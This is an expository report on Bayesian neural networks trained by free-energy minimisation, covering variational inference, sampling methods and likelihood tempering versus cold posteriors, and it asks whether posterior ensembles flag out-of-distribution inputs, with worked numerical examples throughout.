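# Bayesian neural networks trained by free energy: posterior ensembles, the weight on the complexity term, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

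## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what counts as an unfamiliar input?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary network has one value for each weight and gives one prediction for each input. In a Bayesian neural network, each draw from the distribution is a complete network with its own prediction, so the draws may disagree about an input. Many researchers assume that disagreement among the draws can indicate that an input is unlike the training data.

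Ordinary networks give little warning of this kind. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the largest of these is its confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 0.825 on smoothed random noise, although none of the ten classes is correct for house numbers or noise.

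They also proved a theorem about ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition, the network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This happens because the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Once an input has been scaled up far enough, it stays in one region, where the top class's lead over the others keeps growing. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so the evidence for images comes from measurements like those above.

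A classifier always returns one of its classes, even when the input is unfamiliar, so a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is reliable. With a warning that the input is unfamiliar, a self-driving car could rely on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system could refer the case to a doctor.

### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before any data arrive. The default is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training set D. For n independent examples, each an input x with a label y, it is a product:

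p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Weights have high posterior probability if they fit the data well and were plausible to begin with. To predict the label of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

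p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice one samples a handful of networks and averages those. This report calls such a set a posterior ensemble.

Neither integral is practical to solve for a neural network. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that the likelihood depends on the weights through a complicated nonlinear function, and that modern networks have millions or billions of weights. Brute force is infeasible even for a small network, since trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because very different weights can fit the data almost equally well.

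Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. One method is a long random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability, which is accurate in the limit of infinitely many steps but takes a great deal of computation. Another, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian around one good solution. A third, variational inference, searches a simple family of distributions for the member q(w) closest to the posterior, which amounts to minimising a free energy.

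"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions q and p is

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)]

with E_q standing for the average over draws from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping q and p changes the value. Take a single weight whose prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If q has the same width but mean 1, the divergence is 0.5. If q keeps the mean at 0 but narrows to a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is about 1.8. So a distribution can be far from the prior simply by being much more certain.

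The negative log-likelihood, −log p(D | w), measures the fit to the data and sums one term per training example. Training an ordinary classifier already minimises this sum, under the name cross-entropy. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01, so the sum penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

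Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A blurry photograph may not contain enough information to identify the object, and more training data will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it.

Suppose a posterior ensemble gives an average probability of 0.5 that a photograph shows a cat. If every sampled network gives 0.5, the photograph is ambiguous under all of them, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the networks give 0.99 and the other half give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is almost all epistemic. A single network outputs only one probability, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

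### Measuring calibration and detection

A classifier has good calibration if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, define by sorting test predictions into bins of similar confidence:

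ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ of the n predictions fall in bin m, with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. For example, suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins at a confidence of 0.5. The lower bin holds 20 predictions with average confidence 0.40, of which 7 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.35 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.05. The upper bin holds 80 with average confidence 0.90, of which 60 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.13. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. With ten equally common classes, a program that ignores its input and gives each class a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but is right only one time in ten.

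Detecting unfamiliar inputs needs different measures. A detector gives each input an uncertainty score, such as one minus the confidence, and raises a warning when the score is above a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without a warning when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

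AUROC and FPR@95 can leave very different impressions. For the CIFAR-10 classifier and the house numbers, Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable, but an FPR@95 of 0.783, which means that more than three quarters of the house numbers were accepted as familiar. Newer and larger models still have this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, against three sets of unfamiliar images. With confidence as the score, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%. On the hardest set, it fell from 83.2% for a small network to 56.2% for a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data, which still missed most of the unfamiliar images.

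The usual baseline for both calibration and detection is the deep ensemble: several ordinary networks, trained separately from different random starts, whose predictions one averages. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, put it forward as a simple non-Bayesian alternative, and it has proved hard to beat. According to Arbel and colleagues, deep ensembles typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian methods. The common explanation is that separate training runs end at different peaks of the posterior, while variational inference tends to settle around one. (Some researchers for this reason regard a deep ensemble as a crude sample from the posterior, so the label "non-Bayesian" is open to dispute.)

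The baseline is still in use. In one comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which used disagreement among networks as the score, a deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.658 and a standard variational network reached 0.622. A single network scored exactly 0.5 because disagreement requires at least two networks. Even the ensemble's AUROC is too low to rely on.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

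The technical term for an unfamiliar input is out-of-distribution (OOD), as opposed to in-distribution. The term has no agreed mathematical definition. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity may lead people to mistake progress on one kind of OOD data for progress on all kinds. They distinguish four kinds, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

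Formal definitions also differ. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames OOD detection as a hypothesis test of whether a single input came from the training distribution or a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) defines OOD inputs as those from a distribution whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. *GradPCA* (2025) defines them as all inputs outside the set that the model can classify correctly.

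For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of an aeroplane is OOD under any of these definitions. A cartoon of a cat is not OOD under the definition by labels, because "cat" is one of the training labels, but it probably is under the definition by the distribution of images. Under the definition by competence, it depends on whether the classifier gets cartoons right. Researchers call the aeroplane a semantic shift, because it belongs to a new class, and the cartoon a covariate shift, because the input has changed but the label has not. For covariate shifts, many users would prefer a correct answer to a warning.

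This report follows D'Angelo and Henning's *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) in calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable under the distribution p(x) of the training inputs, or if it lies outside the support of p(x), the set of inputs that p(x) can produce. They adopt this as a working definition and don't claim that it captures what people mean by the term. Its weakness is that whether an input counts as OOD depends on how finely one describes the inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, a model of p(x) that tracks breeds makes each dog breed a hundred times less probable than each cat breed, so every dog looks more unfamiliar than every cat.

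We don't know p(x) for photographs either. Experiments use a second dataset as the unfamiliar inputs, as with CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so each AUROC describes one pair of datasets and may not generalise to another. A theorem in *GradPCA* states that for every detector there is some distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which it does no better than guessing, since an opponent can choose inputs that the detector accepts. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that perfect detection is impossible in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, because the same input could have come from either.

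### Why good calibration does not give good detection

Training minimises the average loss over familiar inputs. It can therefore produce good calibration on those inputs, but, as D'Angelo and Henning observe, nothing in the loss controls the network's uncertainty elsewhere. The ECE is normally computed on test data from the training distribution, so it does not measure calibration on unfamiliar inputs either. AUROC also differs from the ECE because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration of a good classifier but leave the AUROC of a confidence-based detector unchanged.

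A well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence on some familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. A detector that uses only confidence will flag these photographs as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from images of classes absent from ImageNet in this way, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

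Improving one property can damage the other. One remedy for overconfidence is to add unfamiliar examples to the training data and penalise confidence on them. Huang and colleagues note that this helps detection but can make the network too cautious on familiar inputs.

### The conjecture

Epistemic uncertainty seems to offer a way to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The sampled networks should all give similarly uncertain predictions for an ambiguous but familiar photograph, whereas their predictions should conflict for an unfamiliar one. The rest of this report examines the conjecture that networks sampled from the posterior agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

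The argument for it is that the training data force every probable network to give similar answers where there are data, and leave the networks free to differ where there are none. A Gaussian process, which is a distribution directly over functions, does behave like this in its most common form, which uses an RBF kernel. With this kernel, function values are strongly correlated only at nearby inputs, so the spread of plausible functions shrinks around the training points and keeps its full prior width far away from them. D'Angelo and Henning argue that neural networks do not, in general, inherit this behaviour.

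Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, still call Bayesian networks promising for OOD detection because they represent epistemic uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits) as the familiar data and at most 5,000 training examples, their Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. Small training sets are the most favourable case for Bayesian networks, since epistemic uncertainty is largest when data are scarce.

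The conjecture can fail if the networks disagree about familiar inputs, which causes false alarms, or agree about unfamiliar ones, which then go undetected. When either failure appears in an experiment, its cause is hard to identify because the exact posterior of a large network is infeasible to compute, and the approximation used instead may be at fault.

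## How does minimising a free energy train a distribution over weights?

Variational inference turns the infeasible problem of computing a posterior into a minimisation problem, which neural-network software already handles well. The quantity to minimise is the free energy. For a weight distribution q, a prior p and a loss L(w) summed over the training examples, Huang and colleagues define it as

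F(q) = E_q[L(w)] + β KL(q || p)

The first term is the average loss of networks drawn from q. The second is the complexity term, the KL divergence from q to the prior, multiplied by a positive number β, the complexity weight. Minimising only the first term would concentrate q on the weights that fit the training data best, giving an ordinary single network, while minimising only the second would make q equal to the prior. The q that minimises the sum lies between these extremes and has an exact formula.

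### The exact minimiser

Suppose first that q can be any distribution at all. Define

q*(w) = p(w) exp(−L(w)/β) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(w) exp(−L(w)/β) dw

The constant Z makes the total probability equal to 1. Taking logarithms gives log q*(w) = log p(w) − L(w)/β − log Z, and putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q || q*) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)] + E_q[L(w)]/β + log Z

The first term on the right is KL(q || p). Multiplying through by β and rearranging, one finds

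F(q) = β KL(q || q*) − β log Z

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only if q equals q*, so q* is the unique minimiser. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial on guarantees for learning algorithms, calls q* the Gibbs posterior and credits the general result to Donsker and Varadhan.

An example with only two possible networks shows the compromise. Let network A have loss 1 and network B loss 2, let the prior give each a probability of one half, and set β = 1. Then q* gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27, and the free energy is 1.38. Putting all the probability on A lowers the average loss to 1 but raises the complexity term to log 2, or 0.69, so the free energy is 1.69. Keeping the prior makes the complexity term zero, but the average loss is then 1.5, and so is the free energy.

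### Why β = 1 gives the Bayes posterior

If L is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1, then exp(−L(w)) is the likelihood p(D | w). The formula for q* becomes Bayes' rule, and Z becomes p(D), which statisticians call the evidence. The identity above now reads

F(q) = KL(q || p(w | D)) − log p(D)

The divergence is never negative, so −F(q) is never larger than log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising the free energy. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, credit Zellner (1988) with viewing the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. If L is some other loss, q* still exists, and they call it a generalised posterior. Values of β other than 1 give a tempered posterior, which the next section discusses.

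Evaluating F(q) requires only the loss, the prior and q. The integral p(D), which makes Bayes' rule impractical, enters only as a constant, so one can minimise F without computing p(D).

In practice q has to come from a family simple enough to store and sample from. The identity still holds for every member of the family, so minimising F finds the member with the smallest divergence KL(q || q*). We cannot tell from the minimum value of F how large that divergence is, because log Z is unknown. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015) shows that, under certain conditions on the loss and the data, replacing the Gibbs posterior with a variational approximation does not slow the convergence to the best possible prediction, provided that the divergence between the two stays small enough. This guarantee covers prediction error but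 not disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

### The cost of one weight

The usual family is the mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent and gives each a Gaussian with mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. This doubles the number of values to learn, so a network with 25 million weights has 50 million trainable numbers.

If the prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the complexity term has a closed form:

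KL(q || p) = Σᵢ [ log(s/σᵢ) + (σᵢ² + mᵢ²)/(2s²) − ½ ]

For one weight with q = N(0.5, 0.1²) and prior N(0, 1), the three parts of the KL divergence are log 10 = 2.303, (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 and −0.5, which add up to about 1.93 nats. A nat is the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. The distance between the two means contributes 0.125 of the total, and the narrow width of q contributes the rest.

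The slopes of this formula show what the complexity term does during training. Its derivative with respect to the mean is mᵢ/s², a steady pull towards zero that is identical to weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting. Its derivative with respect to the variance is ½(1/s² − 1/σᵢ²). For the weight above that is −49.5, so the complexity term favours a much wider distribution. The average loss usually favours a narrower one, because random changes to a weight tend to damage the predictions. How much they damage them depends on the curvature of the loss, its second derivative L″. Using the derivative of the average loss from Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, one finds that the two effects balance where

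1/σᵢ² = 1/s² + E_q[L″ᵢ]/β

A weight that doesn't affect the training loss has zero curvature, so its distribution keeps the full width of the prior. If its mean is also zero, it adds nothing to the complexity term. A weight that strongly affects the training predictions gets a narrow distribution. With s = 1 and β = 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a curvature of 99. For the conjecture from the previous section to hold in a mean-field network, the training data would have to narrow the distributions of some weights and leave others wide, and the weights left wide would have to affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

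### The training algorithm

The expected loss E_q[L(w)] has no closed form for a deep network, so the algorithm estimates it from random draws. The algorithm must also keep σᵢ from becoming negative during training. A common solution is to store the log-variance ρᵢ = log σᵢ², which can take any value. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) uses σᵢ = log(1 + exp(ρᵢ)) instead. The procedure with log-variances is as follows.

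1. Choose starting values for the means, as for an ordinary network, and small starting values for the variances.
2. Pick a minibatch, a random subset of B of the n training examples.
3. For each weight, draw a random number εᵢ from N(0, 1) and set wᵢ = mᵢ + σᵢεᵢ.
4. Run the network with these weights on the minibatch, and multiply the summed loss by n/B to estimate the loss on the whole training set.
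5. Use backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, to find the derivative gᵢ of this estimate with respect to each wᵢ.
6. Compute the gradient for each mean, gᵢ + βmᵢ/s², and for each log-variance, ½gᵢεᵢσᵢ + ½β(σᵢ²/s² − 1).
7. Move each mean and log-variance a small step against its gradient, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is the reparameterisation trick. The means and variances determine which weights are likely to be drawn, but one cannot differentiate a random draw directly. Writing the draw wᵢ as a fixed function of mᵢ, σᵢ and outside noise εᵢ solves this, because the derivative of wᵢ is then 1 with respect to mᵢ and εᵢ with respect to σᵢ. Blundell and colleagues prove that the resulting gradients are unbiased, meaning correct on average over many draws.

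Suppose the weight from the earlier example has m = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and the draw is ε = 1.2, so the network runs with w = 0.62. If backpropagation returns g = 3, then with β = 1 and s = 1 the gradient is 3.5 for the mean and 0.18 − 0.495 = −0.315 for the log-variance, so the step lowers the mean and widens the distribution. A different draw might have shrunk the variance, and the updates settle down only on average over many steps. Graves found that one draw per example is usually enough for a large dataset, although more draws sometimes improve the result.

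The factor n/B in step 4 is easy to get wrong. Many programs leave the minibatch loss unscaled and divide the complexity term by the number of minibatches, which gives the same balance over a full pass through the data. A program that averages the loss over examples but leaves the complexity term whole in effect multiplies β by n. The minibatches need not get equal shares of the complexity term. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving the first minibatch of each pass about half of it, the second a quarter, and so on.

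To make a prediction after training, one samples a posterior ensemble of networks from q and averages their class probabilities. The ensemble can be any size, but each network must be run separately. In practice, Graves skipped the sampling and used only the means of q, which gives good accuracy but no measure of disagreement between networks.

### Where the objective came from

Before this objective was used for uncertainty, Hinton and van Camp (1993) derived it from data compression to try to prevent overfitting, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs. The best network is the one that makes the whole message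 shortest. Precise weights take many digits to transmit, but imprecise weights cause larger errors, which also take more digits.

Their "bits back" argument shows that the description length of an imprecise weight is a KL divergence. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value w from q. Encoding w with a code based on the prior takes −log p(w) nats, plus a constant for the number of digits. After reconstructing the correct outputs, the receiver can rerun the sender's learning algorithm, obtain the same q and work out which random bits the sender used. The message therefore also conveys those bits, which amount to −log q(w) nats plus the same constant. Subtracting them leaves log q(w) − log p(w), whose average over q is KL(q || p). The weight with a KL divergence of 1.93 nats thus takes about 2.8 bits to describe. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and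 Bits-Back Coding*, trace this kind of coding back to Wallace in 1990.

The name "free energy" comes from physics. At temperature 1, the Helmholtz free energy is a system's expected energy minus its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Hinton and van Camp borrowed the result that the Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with energy, minimises this quantity. The free energy of a neural network at β = 1 has the same form if the energy of a set of weights is L(w) − log p(w). The Boltzmann distribution for that energy is q*.

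Hinton and van Camp could compute exact derivatives only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Eighteen years later, Graves observed that the method was not widely used, and he blamed the difficulty of solving the integrals by hand. He estimated them by sampling instead, which works for almost any network. He tested this on a speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights. Learning a mean and a variance for each weight gave a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training, and the network did not overfit. However, his gradient for the variances replaced the curvature with squared first derivatives, an approximation that is exact only if the network models the data perfectly. Blundell and colleagues removed this bias with the reparameterised draw in step 3 and called their method Bayes by Backprop. Their method also does not require a Gaussian prior.

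### How IVON gets variances cheaply

Bayes by Backprop scaled poorly to large networks. Its gradients are noisy, and it has to learn the variances by gradient descent, as millions of additional parameters. Ordinary deep learning meanwhile relied on Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses the average squared gradient to adjust the step size.

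Khan and Rue show that using natural gradients removes much of the extra work. A natural gradient rescales the ordinary one so that the length of a step measures how much the distribution q changes, rather than how much its parameters change. For a Gaussian q, this gives a variant of Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. The precision of q, which is one over its variance, becomes a running average of the curvature of the loss, and this average also sets the step size for the mean. An optimiser that already keeps such an average can therefore calculate the variances from it.

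The Improved Variational Online Newton method (IVON), which Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) present in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, applies this at scale. For each weight it stores a mean m and a running average h of the curvature per training example. For n examples and β = 1, the standard deviation is

σ = 1 / √(n(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay and takes the place of the prior. This matches the balance equation above. With 50,000 examples, h = 0.00198 and δ = 0.00002, the standard deviation is again 0.1.

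Computing the curvature directly would be slow, so IVON estimates it from the gradient g that it needs anyway, as g(w − m)/σ². To see why this works, suppose the slope of the loss is a at the mean and the curvature is c. At the sampled weight w = m + σε, the gradient is a + cσε. Multiplying by (w − m)/σ², which equals ε/σ, gives aε/σ + cε². Over many draws ε averages to 0 and ε² averages to 1, so the estimate averages to c. Single estimates are very noisy and may be negative, so IVON averages them over a long stretch of training to get h. A small correction term stops h + δ from falling by more than half in one step, which keeps the variance positive.

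The extra work is drawing the random weights and doing a few multiplications. An earlier natural-gradient method, VOGN, needed a separate gradient for every training example. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, VOGN took 0.68 hours to train a small image classifier, while IVON and AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, both took 0.38 hours. IVON was somewhat slower than AdamW on larger networks. Training a GPT-2 language model with 355 million weights took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 with AdamW. The speed advantage over VOGN applies only to training, because averaging 64 sampled networks at test time, as Shen and colleagues do, still requires running all 64.

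### Sampling without a family

Monte Carlo methods have the same target q* but do not assume that it has a particular shape. They need only the function U(w) = L(w)/β − log p(w), because q*(w) is proportional to exp(−U(w)) and the calculation does not require the unknown constant Z. They repeatedly change one complete set of weights and save copies along the way, instead of learning a mean and variance for each weight.

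Langevin dynamics makes each move with a gradient step and a random kick:

w ← w − (η/2)∇U(w) + noise from N(0, η)

Here ∇U is the gradient of U and η is the step size. With the gradient step alone, the weights would settle at a minimum of U. The kicks keep pushing them away from it, and the two are scaled so that, for very small η, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its probability under q*. Larger steps distort the sampled distribution. For a target of N(0, 1), a step size of 0.1 gives samples with a variance of 1.026, and a step size of 1 gives 1.33.

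*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) made this practical by computing the gradient from a minibatch. The choice of minibatch adds noise, but the variance of that noise shrinks with η², while the variance of the noise added deliberately shrinks only with η, so the minibatch noise becomes negligible by comparison as η falls towards zero. Small steps explore slowly, however, so in practice the step size stays above zero and some error remains. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with momentum and reduces the error by repeatedly shrinking the step size and saving a sample at the end of each cycle.

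Hamiltonian Monte Carlo travels further between samples. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height at each point is U(w). In each round, the method gives the puck a random momentum, follows its path through many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. The total energy, U(w) plus kinetic energy, would stay constant on an exact path, but it drifts because the computer only approximates the path. If the total energy has fallen, the method always accepts the end point. If the energy has risen by Δ, the method accepts with probability exp(−Δ), and after a rejection it counts the old sample again. This test corrects the error from the finite step size, and the distribution of the samples converges to q* as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

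The test and the path both require the loss on the entire training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the method on a 20-layer image classifier using 512 of Google's specialised processors, and each sample still took about an hour. They compared the computation for several methods on CIFAR-10, measured in passes through the training data:

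| Method | Networks averaged | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 500 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 50 | 800 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 25,000 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 4,500 | 50,000 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 720 | 50,000,000 |

The variational figure includes the ordinary training run that supplied the starting means. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took more than 60,000 times as much computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it to get the best available picture of the true posterior, as a standard for judging faster methods, and don't propose it for practical use.

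## What exactly does the weight on the complexity term change?

The complexity weight β sets how many times training counts each example. If the loss is the summed negative log-likelihood, the minimiser q* from the previous section becomes

q*(w) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". At β = 0.1 the likelihood appears to the tenth power, so q* is the posterior that ordinary Bayesian inference would give for ten copies of every example. At β = 10 each example counts as a tenth of one. This operation is likelihood tempering.

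A different operation often goes by the same name. Wenzel and colleagues raise the whole posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(w) × p(D | w)]^(1/T)

The result is a cold posterior if the temperature T is below 1 and a warm posterior if T is above 1. Both operations give the Bayes posterior when their parameter is 1 and a sharper posterior when it is below 1.

The literature uses "tempered", "cold" and "warm" inconsistently. Arbel and colleagues use "tempered" for the whole posterior raised to a power. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, temper only the likelihood but call the result "cold" when the temperature is below 1. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) describes warm posteriors as those in which the prior has a stronger effect, which is true of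 tempering the likelihood but not, in general, of tempering the whole posterior. The only safe way to tell which is meant is to check whether the exponent in the formula covers the prior.

### Two objectives

The difference is easiest to see after splitting up the complexity term. With H(q) = −E_q[log q(w)] for the entropy of q, the definition of the KL divergence gives KL(q || p) = −E_q[log p(w)] − H(q). The two objectives are then

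Likelihood tempering: E_q[L] − β E_q[log p] − β H(q)

Cold or warm posterior: E_q[L] − E_q[log p] − T H(q)

Lowering β weakens both the prior and the entropy relative to the data, whereas lowering T weakens only the entropy.

For a mean-field Gaussian with prior N(0, s²), this changes the balance equation for the width of each weight. With likelihood tempering it is the equation from the previous section,

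1/σᵢ² = 1/s² + E_q[L″ᵢ]/β

and the same calculation for a cold posterior gives

1/σᵢ² = (1/s² + E_q[L″ᵢ])/T

If the training loss is very sensitive to a weight, the curvature L″ is much larger than 1/s² and the two equations give almost the same width. But if a weight doesn't affect the training loss, likelihood tempering leaves it with the prior's standard deviation s whatever the value of β, while a cold posterior narrows it to √T × s, which is a tenth of the prior's width at T = 0.01. According to the conjecture, sampled networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs because of the weights that the data leave free. Results about one kind of temperature therefore may not apply to the other.

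The kind of tempering a paper studies usually depends on its training method. A variational program already contains the complexity term, so multiplying it by β takes one line of code. In Langevin dynamics, the easy change is to reduce the variance of the random kicks from η to ηT and leave the gradient step alone, which produces samples from the cold posterior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) gives a numerical reason for changing the kicks instead of scaling the log-posterior directly, which could make the calculation unstable. A sampler can also temper only the likelihood if the kicks stay at full size and only the log-likelihood is multiplied by 1/β.

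### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model has a single unknown number w, with prior N(0, 1). Ten measurements of w, each with noise variance 1, have an average of 1. For Gaussians, precisions add up. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and the measurements contribute 10, or 10/β after tempering. The tempered posterior is then a Gaussian with

mean = 10/(10 + β), variance = β/(10 + β)

Raising the whole posterior to the power 1/T instead multiplies its precision by 1/T, which gives

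mean = 10/11, variance = T/11

| Value of β or T | Mean, likelihood tempering | Variance, likelihood tempering | Mean, whole posterior | Variance, whole posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.909 | 0.0091 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

At β = 0.1, the estimate moves most of the way from 0.909 to the sample average of 1 because the prior has little influence. At β = 10, it lies halfway between the sample average and the prior mean. Changing T does not affect the estimate. Setting β or T to 0.1 gives similar variances, but setting either to 10 gives very different ones.

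More data would shrink these differences. With 1,000 measurements instead of ten, the variances at 0.1 agree to within 0.1%, and both means are within 0.001 of the sample average. The differences remain in a large neural network, because its training data constrain many of its weights only weakly.

The same pattern holds for linear regression with many weights. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that cooling the posterior leaves the mean of its mean-field approximation unchanged and multiplies every variance by T. They prefer cold posteriors for correcting a variance that is too large, because tempering the likelihood would also shift the mean. A neural network's posterior is not Gaussian, so changing T can shift its average prediction too. Changing T still leaves the posterior's peaks in place,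 whereas changing β moves them.

### The limits at zero and infinity

As β falls to zero, the prior loses its influence and q* concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss. In the example, it concentrates on w = 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate. A classifier that gets every training example right may have no lowest-loss weights, because scaling up its last layer makes the correct answers more confident and brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. As the prior's influence vanishes, nothing stops the weights from growing.

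As T falls to zero, the posterior concentrates on its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is 0.909 in the example. For a network with a Gaussian prior, ordinary training with weight decay is a search for the MAP estimate, and the weight decay keeps the weights finite.

*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* describes the limit as T approaches 0 as a deep ensemble, with all the probability at the separate peaks of the posterior. Strictly, this requires peaks of equal height. If one peak is a nat lower than another in log-probability at T = 1, its relative density at temperature T is exp(−1/T), or about 10⁻⁴³ at T = 0.01. The comparison better describes samplers in practice, because a cold sampler tends to stay near whichever peak it reaches, and runs from different starts would end up at different peaks. A single mean-field Gaussian shrinks to one network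 in the same limit.

At the other extreme, a very large β gives back the prior, as if there were no data. In the example, raising T above 11 makes the warm posterior wider than the prior, and so less certain about w. No value of β can do this here, since the variance β/(10 + β) is always below the prior's variance of 1.

### When the two operations coincide

Raising a Gaussian prior N(0, s²) to the power 1/T and normalising gives N(0, Ts²). A cold posterior with prior variance s² is therefore identical to the likelihood-tempered posterior with β = T and prior variance Ts². *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) uses this equivalence to treat the two together.

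In the example, with β = 0.1 and a prior variance of 0.1, the prior contributes a precision of 10 and the measurements contribute 100. The mean is therefore 100/110 = 0.909 and the variance is 1/110 = 0.0091, which match the values in the table for T = 0.1.

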